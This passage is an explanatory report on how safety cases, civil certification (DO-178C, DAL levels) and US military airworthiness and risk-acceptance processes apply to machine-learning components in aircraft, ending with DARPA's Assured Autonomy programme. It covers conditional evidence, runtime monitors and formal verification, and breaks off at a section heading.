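# Safety cases for machine learning in military and civil aircraft

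## What is a safety case, and why does machine learning strain it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and, in Britain, military aircraft. To establish that a civil aircraft is acceptably safe, the manufacturer instead shows an authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that its design complies with published rules.

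Both routes developed around software that people write from stated requirements. In machine learning, a training algorithm instead adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a body of data, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Manufacturers and air forces want such models for jobs that ordinary programming handles badly, such as picking out a runway in poor visibility, and somebody has to decide whether the model is safe enough to fly.

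### Claim, argument and evidence

The safety case owes much of its present form to British industrial regulation. Until 1974, British safety law mostly prescribed specific fixes for specific hazards, usually after an accident, and regulators could not keep these rules up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set goals instead. In 1988, explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to regulations that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, adopts Cullen's reasoning that the people who run a dangerous system understand it best, so they should have to show, first to themselves, that they run it safely.

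A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that a helicopter is acceptably safe for night rescue over the sea. The evidence includes test reports, analyses, and training records from engineers and operators. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until each rests on something an inspector can examine. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) uses the wider term "assurance case" when the claim concerns a property other than safety, such as correct function.

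In an example from the Military Aviation Authority, three smaller claims support the claim that the aircrew are competent for the tasks they fly.

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The crew are qualified | They passed an approved course under competent instructors | Course reports, instructors' certificates, logbooks |
| The crew are current | Before every flight someone checks their recent flying against a set minimum | Flying orders, currency records, proof of monthly logbook checks |
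| Someone assesses the crew periodically | Orders require it and the squadron does it | The orders, and proof that assessments take place |

The monthly check is listed as separate evidence because a logbook proves little if nobody reads it. The wording "for the tasks they fly" also matters, because a case that covers ordinary transport flights does not automatically cover night-vision flying or air-to-air refuelling, which may require extra training.

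Each step in an argument like this gives good reason to believe the next but doesn't prove it, so reviewers have to judge how good the reason is. Rushby finds no generally agreed method for making that judgement, and he warns that reviewers tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. After the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review criticised the length and language of military safety cases and the small part that operators played in them. The Military Aviation Authority adds that many cases were just stores of documents with nothing linking them to the claim. It also describes an "apologetic" kind of case, in which a team gathers the paperwork it already has and then builds the best argument that the paperwork supports.

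### Safety case and showing of compliance

In civil certification, the authority and industry agree in advance on what an applicant must produce, and the applicant then shows that it has produced it. For airborne software, the agreed document is DO-178C, published in December 2011, which contains 71 objectives for the most critical software. *Explicate '78* (Holloway, 2015) reports that compliance with DO-178C's predecessor had been the main way to win approval for airliner software for about two decades.

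DO-178C does not spell out the argument behind those objectives. Rushby reconstructs part of it from the section on reviewing high-level requirements, the first detailed description of what the software must do. He takes the underlying claim to be that these requirements correctly represent the requirements of the larger system. Two objectives support this claim directly. One is that nothing is missing or wrong, and the other is that nothing is included that the system does not require. There are five other objectives, including that the requirements be verifiable, and he interprets some of them as ways to raise confidence in the two main checks. Holloway, a researcher at NASA, did the same for all of DO-178C, and the FAA later published Holloway and Graydon (2018), *Explicate '78*, a study of how far assurance cases apply to digital systems.

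The civil method has a strong record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that he knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. But this record is good evidence only for systems that resemble earlier ones. An applicant with a new technique may propose an alternative method under DO-178C if it can explain why the method meets the objectives, but this is hard to do when the reasons for the objectives are not written down.

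An explicit safety argument is compulsory in British military aviation. The Military Aviation Authority's regulation *Air System Safety Cases* requires a safety case for every aircraft that is on the UK military register or due to join it, except drones in the lower-risk categories. In American defence, explicit safety arguments for machine learning appear mainly as a research method, in programmes such as Assured Autonomy at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

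The Military Aviation Authority attributes the difference from civil practice to how the aircraft are used. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue that their own part is safe. These arguments fit together because airliners fly in a stable and well-understood setting. Military aircraft change tasks and surroundings, often to dangerous ones, so one person has to be responsible for a single safety argument that covers the aircraft, crew and environment.

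People in both fields nevertheless use "safety case" for any set of documents meant to persuade the authority. According to the same manual, even within British military aviation the term had been used "liberally, inconsistently and with a variety of prefixes". The difference between showing compliance and making a safety case matters for machine learning because an applicant who shows compliance needs an agreed list of objectives that fits the technology, while the writer of a safety case can start without one but has to justify every step of the argument.

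### How conventional avionics software earns approval

Three documents carry most of the load for conventional airborne software:

- ARP4761A describes the methods of safety assessment, by which engineers ask how each function could fail and what would follow.
- ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, including how requirements pass down to individual items of software and hardware.
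- DO-178C covers the software items.

The severity of a failure largely determines the design assurance level (DAL), a grade of rigour from A to E. Level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, and level E where it would not affect safety. Authorities also set numerical probability targets for system failures according to their severity. For software, the DAL mostly determines how much checking the developer must do and how much of it someone independent must do.

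Suppose a system is required to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. A programmer turns this requirement into one line of code with two conditions, height below 500 and gear up. Engineers record a link between the requirement and that line. Such links provide two-way traceability, which means that every requirement has code that implements it and every piece of code has a requirement that explains why it is there.

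Testers then write tests from the requirement and measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. At level C the tests must execute every statement, which a single test at 400 feet with the gear up does. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it needs a second test in which the warning stays silent. Level A also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which takes three tests: 400 feet with the gear up, 400 feet with the gear down, and 600 feet with the gear up.

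The main use of coverage is to expose code that no requirement calls for, not to measure how well the software performs. If the programmer had left in a branch that silences the warning during a radio check, no requirement would mention it and no test drawn from the requirements would reach it. The coverage report would show that the tests never ran the branch, and someone would have to explain it or remove it.

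### Where a neural network breaks the chain

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*, called weights, adds further numbers *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*, which gives *f*(*Wx* + *b*). Training sets the values of *W* and *b*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains how this affects the usual evidence.

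The first difficulty is writing the requirements. An engineer can require a camera system to find the runway from three kilometres away, but cannot write down what a runway looks like as a pattern of pixels. The training images supply that part of the specification. If none of them shows a runway under snow, the specification is incomplete, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements will not find the gap.

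Machine learning also weakens traceability from requirements to design. The weights are effectively the design of the function, since different weights make a different function. Yet no single weight corresponds to "runway" or "three kilometres", and an engineer reading the weights cannot tell which requirement each one serves. Engineers can still link a requirement to the training data, and the data to a particular version of the model, but these links show where the weights came from without explaining what each one does.

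Structural coverage then no longer distinguishes thorough testing from poor testing. The code that runs a network is a handful of loops that multiply and add, and every input passes through all of them, so one test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Suppose the runway detector has learned to respond to any pair of long bright parallel lines, and so reports a runway when shown a motorway. This fault is the counterpart of the stray branch in the warning code, but it is in the values of the weights, so the coverage report doesn't reveal it.

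The remaining difficulty is how the network behaves on inputs that no one has tried. Conventional code also has more possible inputs than anyone can test, but an engineer can read it and see, for example, that every height below 500 feet follows the same path through the code, so a few well-chosen heights can represent the rest. Nobody can identify such groups by reading a network's weights. The number of possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 24,000 digits. Testers can measure how often a network errs on images like those in the data, but its performance on images unlike them is much harder to demonstrate. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect unintended behaviour to be difficult to detect at the edges of the data.

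They also list the more mundane problem that developers train a model on powerful computers, with software that may not suit a certified aircraft, and then run it on a small embedded processor. Differences between the two systems can change the model's outputs slightly, so evidence from the training computer does not automatically apply to the model on the aircraft.

Despite these problems, a trained network's outputs are consistent with its training data, and similar inputs generally produce similar outputs. Much of the existing safety process also still applies. Engineers can assess what happens to the aircraft if the runway detector fails and apply DO-178C to the loops that run the network, but these methods don't connect the requirement to the network's weights.

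Industry documented that gap in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), a report by a joint committee that SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed in 2019 (SAE AIR6988, EUROCAE ER-022). The committee compared the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way developers build machine learning, and asked what a new standard would need. Besides the problems above, it was concerned about whether training data are sufficient, whether designers and users can interpret what a model does, and how statistical statements about a model fit into a system whose other parts engineers treat as deterministic. It concluded that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. Both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns.

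An explicit safety case can accommodate machine learning where a fixed list of objectives cannot, because it allows new kinds of evidence. But the writer still has to justify why good test results show that the network is safe in a given use. Tracing and coverage used to provide much of that justification. Two substitutes recur in both civil and military aviation. Learning assurance is a disciplined check on data and training, and run-time assurance uses a trusted monitor that can switch to a trusted backup.

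### Kinds of learning

How a model was trained partly determines how much of the chain needs replacing. In supervised learning, developers supply examples labeled with the correct answers, such as images with the runway outlined, and training reduces the difference between the model's answers and the correct ones. An auditor can at least inspect the examples and assess whether they cover the intended conditions.

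Reinforcement learning has no such answer sheet. A program, usually called an agent, tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and training favours actions that lead to more reward over time. Designers now express their intent through the reward formula and the simulator, and mistakes in either can teach the agent unwanted behaviour. For example, if the simulated aircraft turns more tightly than the real one, the agent may come to rely on turns that the real aircraft cannot make.

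A frozen model keeps the weights it had at installation, while an adaptive model continues to learn in service. The FAA calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and intends to approve frozen models first, because test results apply to the model as it was when tested, and an adaptive model may have changed a month later. A model trained by reinforcement learning need not be adaptive, since developers can train it by trial and error on the ground and freeze it before installation.

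Civil authorities have started with the easier cases. EASA will at first accept only supervised learning done on the ground, and not for items at levels A or B. The first issue of the draft standard that followed the Statement of Concerns, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers frozen, supervised models up to level C and leaves reinforcement learning to the second issue. American military researchers have already used agents trained by reinforcement learning to fly a modified F-16.

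The military appears to have accepted a kind of machine learning that is harder to assure, under less settled rules than in civil aviation. Whether it also accepted more risk depends on what else protected the aircraft, what evidence the test teams had, and who had the authority to give approval. This report compares military and civil aviation on these points to find out which evidence, methods and approvals from one would be accepted by the other.

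## Who must be convinced, and how safe is safe enough?

A company that wants to sell an airliner must demonstrate its airworthiness to an authority that neither builds nor flies it. The US Air Force buys and flies its aircraft and also decides whether they are airworthy. US law treats military aircraft as public aircraft, which do not need FAA certification. The Department of Defense instead requires each service to assess the airworthiness of every aircraft it owns, leases, uses or modifies, under that service's own policy.

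A civil applicant who cannot meet a rule must change the design or get the authority's formal agreement to an exemption or an equivalent safeguard. A military programme can instead fly without meeting a requirement if a sufficiently senior official accepts the risk.

### What a civil applicant has to prove

An applicant for a type certificate, the civil approval of an aircraft design, must show that the design meets every applicable rule, and the FAA must then find that it does. The applicant, and later the certificate holder, remains legally responsible for compliance, according to a US Air Force bulletin on military versions of civil aircraft.

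For large aeroplanes, the main rule on system failures is section 25.1309 of the American regulations, and EASA has a closely matching one. Both require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
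| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work, some inconvenience | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No target | E |

The rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and official guidance gives the figures. Engineers calculate the average probability of a failure per flight hour by dividing its probability on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The FAA added this requirement to its rule in 2024, which brought the rule closer to EASA's.

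The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, which gives 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. For convenience, they assumed without counting that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each one is allowed a hundredth of 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

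These targets suit parts that break at random. A software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it, so DO-178C does not treat a software level as a failure rate. In the safety assessment, meeting the objectives for the DAL counts as adequate protection against errors.

The architecture can reduce the DAL of individual parts. If two independent parts must both go wrong to cause a catastrophe, ARP4754B allows level B for both, or level A for one and level C for the other. The second option matters for learned components because the draft civil standard for machine learning goes no higher than level C.

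The authority's independence has limits. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX classed unwanted activation of MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down, as only a major failure in normal flight, because Boeing assumed pilots would recognise and counter it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The severity class was wrong, so the probability target and the rigour that followed from it were wrong too. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's oversight of manufacturers' employees who make findings on its behalf.

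### What a military programme has to prove

The military counterpart to the civil rules is the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (MIL-HDBK-516). It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and each entry gives a criterion, a standard for judging whether the design meets it, and a method of compliance. The handbook is only guidance, so each aircraft needs a certification basis, which is the agreed list for that aircraft. The programme's chief engineer selects the criteria that apply and adapts the standards and methods to the aircraft, a step known as tailoring.

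Revision C of the handbook dates from 2014 but has been amended since. The *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library*, a list of current documents from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, includes Change Notice 9 of November 2024. For a new aircraft, the US Air Force's technical airworthiness authority approves the exact version and change notices that the programme will use.

The US Air Force's technical airworthiness authority is a senior engineering official. Under the 2022 airworthiness instruction, reissued with the *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum* (2024), this official's experts check the programme's evidence against each criterion. An unmet criterion indicates a possible hazard, and the programme must remove the hazard or have the appropriate official accept the risk before the authority approves the aircraft. The Air Force issued a new edition in June 2025, which the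 Air Force Test Center (2025) has given precedence over its own rules.

The US Air Force's current policy, *Airworthiness* (2025), requires the airworthiness office to be independent enough of both the acquisition programme and the operators to assess aircraft objectively, although the office and the programme belong to the same service. The policy also gives commanders a freedom that civil airlines lack. They can fly a mission without an assessment or approval if getting one in time isn't feasible, provided they take prudent steps to reduce the risk.

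#### The Air Force's advisory on learned functions

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), known as AA-22-02, applies this process to machine learning. It calls neural networks and other learned software "complex functions". These typically do not meet all of the handbook's verification expectations for computer systems and software, so programmes that use them for safety-critical functions may need special architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance. The advisory tells programmes to consult the airworthiness experts early.

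The advisory doesn't forbid learned functions, but it doesn't specify which architecture would be good enough or what the tailored criteria should contain. It also groups neural networks with "similar non-deterministic algorithms", although a frozen network on suitable hardware always gives the same output for the same input. The objection that conventional testing and analysis may not be sufficient still applies to such a network. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) likewise sees no way yet to prescribe a solution without architectural mitigation.

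Tailoring and risk acceptance can both allow the same aircraft to fly, but they leave different records. With tailoring, the authority agrees to a new method of compliance for a neural network, and the programme complies if it follows that method. With risk acceptance, the old method stays in place, the network fails it, and somebody has to accept the risk of the unmet criterion. If the tailored method is weak, a known shortfall could therefore be recorded as compliance. The main protection against this is the technical authority's approval of the certification basis.

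#### Who accepts which risk

The method for grading the risk comes from the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system safety standard. A catalogue lists Change 1, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the current version. The Pentagon has considered replacing the standard with an industry one. NDIA (2023), a presentation at a defence industry conference, lists formal risk acceptance among the ten elements any replacement must have.

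The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020) adapts the standard to flying. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, cause irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. The level of risk depends on a mishap's severity and probability. Pentagon acquisition policy determines who may accept each level.

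| Probability of a catastrophic mishap per flight hour | Level of risk | Who normally accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| From 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻⁵ | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | The program manager |

A catastrophic risk never drops to Low, however small its probability, unless the programme eliminates the hazard. The table also treats 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹² alike, so it cannot show whether a military aircraft meets the civil target.

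According to the US Air Force (2015), the acquisition executive can accept a high risk only if someone of equal rank agrees on behalf of the users. If the two disagree, the system should stay out of use until the programme lowers the risk or operational commanders accept it.

The 2024 memorandum reduced the number of risk acceptance decisions during development. For the largest programmes, the acquisition executive accepts the high risks inherent in the design once, before the first flight, and the Air Force Test Center then manages the test risks. The programme must report any new high risk immediately, and the executive reviews progress at least once a year. For experiments, a single operational chain, such as the Test Center or the Air Force Research Laboratory, assesses the risk, accepts it and approves the flight.

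The Air Force justifies the change by arguing that programmes learn about risks by testing, so delaying a test can leave the later fleet less safe. That is plausible for a learned function, whose behaviour is hard to predict without testing. But the people who judge the risk of an experiment may now work for the organisation that wants the flight. The memorandum's evidence of success concerns time and workload, such as a 77% improvement in the time the T-7A trainer programme needed for software updates under a related change. This evidence does not show whether the decisions were good.

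#### Software under MIL-STD-882E

Under *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), too, engineers assess software without relying on a failure probability. They classify it by how much control it has and how bad the result of an error could be. This assessment is in the mandatory part of the standard.

Software falls into five control categories. Autonomous software controls something dangerous with no possibility of intervention. Semi-autonomous software either leaves time for an independent safeguard to act or prompts an operator to take a predetermined action immediately. Redundant fault-tolerant software either requires another control to complete its command or has independent protection against each hazard. Influential software gives an operator safety information that does not require action to avoid a mishap. Software in the fifth category has no effect on safety.

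Control category and severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5. Suppose a neural network detects other aircraft and steers away from them, and its errors could cause a collision. It has index 1 in either of the first two control categories, so the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. The index falls to 2 if independent fault-tolerant protection exists, and to 3 if the network only gives a pilot information that influences decisions. If the programme omits the work required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution as a High risk.

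Civil aviation would reach a similar grade differently, because the DAL depends on severity and independent protection. Like structural coverage, the code analysis at index 1 reveals very little about the weights. A strict reviewer could judge the work incomplete and record a High risk, though a programme with an agreed tailored method might avoid this.

### A missed aircraft in both systems

Suppose that the detector would meet an aircraft on a collision course once in every 10,000 flight hours, and that it misses 2% of them. If nothing else prevents a collision, the rate is:

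10⁻⁴ encounters per flight hour × 0.02 misses per encounter = 2 × 10⁻⁶ collisions per flight hour

Adding a backup multiplies this by the proportion of missed encounters in which the backup also fails. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the limits set under each system.

| Case | Collisions per flight hour | Large civil aeroplane, target 10⁻⁹ | US Air Force matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 times too frequent | Serious |
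| Backup fails in 1 of 100 missed encounters | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 times too frequent | Medium |
| Backup fails in 1 of 2,000 missed encounters | 10⁻⁹ | Meets the figure | Medium |
| Detector alone, with a thousandth of the traffic | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Twice too frequent | Medium |

The civil applicant could not use the detector alone even if it performed better, because a single failure could then cause a catastrophe. The detector needs a backup, and the backup has to fail independently of it. If the backup is a pilot looking out of the window, haze that hides an aircraft from the camera may hide it from the pilot too. A backup that works in 99% of all encounters may therefore work in a much smaller share of those that the detector missed.

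A learned detector raises a further problem for both systems. Both rely on rigorous development for conventional software instead of assigning it a failure rate. But a detector can work exactly as trained and still miss 2% of aircraft. Developers can measure this rate, at least for conditions like those in their data, so the safety assessment has to account for it even if the code is correct and was developed to a high DAL.

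#### Per flight hour, per sortie or per lifetime

Military probability figures are easy to misread because they use several units. An appendix to MIL-STD-882E gives example probabilities over the whole life of an item. Over an airframe life of 10,000 hours, the detector alone would cause about 0.02 collisions. That is "probable" on the appendix's scale, and a catastrophic risk at that level is High. On the Air Force's scale, which is per flight hour, the same hazard is "remote" and the risk is Serious.

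Confusing the units can also make a military figure look more lenient than it is. The appendix's lowest band covers probabilities below 10⁻⁶ per lifetime, which is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour over 10,000 hours. Someone who ignored the units and compared 10⁻⁶ with the civil 10⁻⁹ would conclude that the military figure was 1,000 times more lenient, when it is ten times stricter.

The US Air Force bulletin lets programmes measure risk per flight hour or per sortie. It encourages crewed programmes to use sorties, which is more cautious because their average sortie lasts more than an hour. Uncrewed aircraft that stay up for many hours may use flight hours. On a 20-hour sortie, the detector's risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour becomes 4 × 10⁻⁵ per sortie. This change of unit alone moves the risk from Serious to High, so a more senior official has to accept it.

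### Comparing the same kind of approval

Approval for experimental military flights, such as those of the X-62A, is more comparable to a civil experimental certificate than to airliner certification, with which people often compare it. The FAA issues experimental certificates for purposes such as research and development. The military equivalent is the US Air Force's Military Flight Release, which replaced its separate experimental, restricted and special releases.

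| Approval | Standard for the design | Limits | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil experimental certificate | No requirement to meet the full design rules | Stated purpose and area, no paying passengers | The operator and crew accept it; the FAA's limits protect the public |
| Military Flight Release | Handbook criteria, usually with some unmet | Stated conditions and period | A named official accepts it |
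| Civil type certificate | Every applicable rule, or an approved exemption or equivalent | The approved flight manual | The certificate holder keeps legal responsibility |
| Military Type Certificate | Substantial compliance with the certification basis | Approved use and service life | A named official accepts it |

Neither experimental approval requires proof of 10⁻⁹. A civil applicant tells the FAA the purpose of the experiment, the expected number of flights and the area where they will take place. The FAA can ask for whatever else it needs to protect the public. The aircraft normally avoids densely populated areas and busy air routes. Europe has a similar approval, the permit to fly, for aircraft that do not meet the ordinary rules but can fly safely under stated conditions.

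The military process is in some ways more formal than the civil one. Under the 2022 instruction, some criteria are expected to be unmet during development testing, but engineers must still tell the test organisation about the hazards and risks and agree on limits with it. At the Air Force Test Center, a chief engineer may personally release a modification that meets the handbook. If any section is unmet, the center's director of engineering decides. Learned functions usually fall short of the software section, so these decisions will tend to go to the director unless the authority has agreed to tailored criteria.

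The gap between the civil and military limits is wider once an aircraft is ready for service. In a civil design, the probability of each catastrophic failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A Military Type Certificate requires substantial compliance, and under the 2022 instruction any Serious or High risk is evidence against compliance. The probability of a catastrophic event must therefore normally be below 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is 1,000 times the civil limit. The technical authority may still grant the certificate if the aircraft exceeds this limit.

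But the 10⁻⁶ boundary is for sorting the risks that remain, not for setting a military design target. The bulletin says programmes do not use its risk process to set design requirements, which come from criteria such as those in MIL-HDBK-516. A military aircraft may therefore do much better than 10⁻⁶ without this appearing in the matrix.

The military and civil systems also differ in whether people harmed by the remaining risk can sue. The US Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process* explains that an approval affirms that the proper authority has accepted the risk to aircrew, ground crew, passengers and third parties. The official who accepts that risk usually isn't exposed to it. American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. In a 1988 case over the death of a Marine helicopter pilot, the Supreme Court also protected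 contractors from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. Airline passengers and their families can usually sue the airline and the manufacturer, which gives civil manufacturers a reason to look for faults that the rules don't mention.

### Extra demands on weapons

An armed military aircraft can be airworthy and still not ready for use. The January 2023 edition of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and that the systems be tested realistically and tested again after changes.

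Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include some supervised systems that defend a base or vehicle against attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive addresses unintended engagements, so complying with it does not help prove that a detector will prevent a collision with another aircraft. An agent that only flies the aircraft does not need this review just because it is a neural network.

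Independent operational testing is a separate check. Under federal law, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes safety, reliability, maintenance and use by ordinary crews. Operational testing can expose problems that developers missed, such as a detector that works for test pilots but produces so many false alarms that a squadron ignores it.

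The office still has its legal duty but has fewer people to carry it out. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Civil certification includes flight testing by the authority but has no equivalent to this test of combat use.

### Is the military standard simply lower?

The figures for aircraft in service support the claim that the military accepts more risk. Military policy also allows approval despite known shortfalls, and allows missions to go ahead without the usual approval if there isn't time to get it. But not every military decision uses a weaker standard than every civil one.

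The number of people exposed accounts for some of the difference. The US Air Force bulletin uses the example of a hazard that destroys an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours. In a 100-hour test programme, the chance of losing an aircraft is about one in 1,000. A fleet that flies 100,000 hours a year would lose an average of one aircraft a year. An airliner type may fly 10 million hours a year. At 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, even the detector with a fairly good backup would cause a collision about every five years, compared with about once a century at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

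Civil standards also vary with the aircraft. FAA guidance from 2011 for small aeroplanes sets a target of 10⁻⁶ catastrophic failures per flight hour for the lightest single-engine class, and reaches 10⁻⁹ only for commuter aircraft. The Air Force moves towards civil standards for passenger transport. Under the 2022 instruction, a programme that buys a commercial aircraft mainly to transport passengers must obtain and maintain FAA type certification.

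Military and civil severity classes also differ, which further complicates the comparison. The Air Force's matrix classes a mishap as catastrophic if it could kill one person, while the civil rules for large aeroplanes can class a fatal injury to a few passengers as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷. Civil authorities also sometimes tolerate a known risk in service. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. It ordered new crew instructions but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

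Military aircraft also put civilians at risk. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, most of them on the airliner. No learned detector was involved, but using one on a military aircraft in shared airspace would also expose civilians to the risk of a collision. An official who accepts that risk accepts it partly on behalf of civilians who have no say in the decision.

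The case for a lower standard is strongest for uncrewed aircraft over an empty range, where a crash may hurt nobody. The Air Force matrix still counts the cost of the aircraft. Destroying a $30 million drone is catastrophic by cost alone. Losing a $5 million drone is "critical", and at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour the risk is Medium. At the same rate, the risk for a $50,000 drone is Low.

For eligible small drones, the Air Force Test Center can also skip the design assessment if it is not reasonable to do one and there is a compelling military need. The center instead reviews the drone's flight history, limits, safety procedures and intended use, and someone must still accept the risk. Civil practice is similar in principle. EASA's risk assessment method for drones requires more assurance for larger aircraft, flights over more people, and busier airspace.

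Flying on a range with little traffic can lower the risk of collision without any improvement to the detector. With a thousandth of the traffic, the detector would still miss 2% of the aircraft it meets, but those misses alone would cause only 2 × 10⁻⁹ collisions per flight hour. That may justify a test flight, but the evidence is mostly about the lack of traffic rather than the detector. If the drone later joins normal traffic, the rate returns to 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the programme needs a new assessment, because a military airworthiness approval covers only the configuration, use and environment that the engineers assessed.

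## How did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme argue that a learned component is safe?

A military official who accepts the risk of a learned function needs evidence of how large that risk is. DARPA set up Assured Autonomy, a research programme scheduled for 2018 to 2022, to develop ways of producing such evidence. *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's description of the programme, gives its goal as continual assurance. Under this approach, developers first make a provisional argument, at design time, that the system is safe and works correctly. Monitors then check the argument during operation, and the argument changes as the system and its surroundings change.

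*Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective bidders by the programme's manager, compares two electronic braking systems. One responds to the driver's pedal, and engineers can assure its safety with models and tests. The other brakes automatically when a trained network detects an obstacle, and those methods are not enough to assure its safety.

### Evidence with conditions attached

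Conditional evidence supports a claim only while certain assumptions hold, whereas ordinary evidence supports it for every use that the safety case covers. A monitor checks the assumptions in operation. Suppose simulations show that a network can locate a runway centreline to within half a metre in daylight with a clean camera. That result doesn't apply when mud covers the lens, but developers can still use it as evidence if a monitor detects the mud and the aircraft responds safely, for example by stopping.

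The design-time work supports "if A, then C", and the monitor supports "A holds now". Together they support the claim that C holds now. The argument fails if the simulations overlooked a condition that matters, if the monitor fails to detect the mud, or if the aircraft can't stop in time. With conditional evidence, developers therefore have to prove less about the network but more about the monitor and the response.

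Neema gave bidders illustrative targets for the programme's three phases.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned components in the system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Items of conditional evidence in the case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials, as a multiple of current practice | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

He put current practice at 10,000 to 100,000 physical trials, so the final target was 10 to 100. That number of trials would be enough only if proofs, simulations and monitors supplied the rest of the evidence.

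### Proof and simulation before operation

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, one of the programme's projects, uses it to show that if a network's input stays within certain bounds, its output does too. For example, suppose one unit of a network computes 3*x* − 2*y* and replaces negative results with zero. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.5 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.2, the lowest possible output is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8 and the highest is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.3. These two calculations bound the output for every combination of *x* and *y* in those ranges, so the combinations in between don't need to be tested.

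A large network chains millions of such calculations, and simple bounds tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to be useful. Tighter methods take more computing time. Vanderbilt aimed to finish a design-time proof for a large image network in under an hour.

The proof also holds only for the stated set of inputs. An engineer can define the set of images that differ from a given image by no more than 2% at any pixel, but can't define the set of all images of a wet runway. A proof can therefore show that small camera noise is harmless, but it doesn't cover a change in the weather.

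Simulation-based testing can cover weather, because a simulator can render rain, clouds and low sun and model the whole aircraft, including the controller. The programme wanted simulations that deliberately provoke unexpected behaviour. These tests can reveal a failure and help engineers find its cause, but they can't prove that no other failures remain.

### Safer training and monitors in operation

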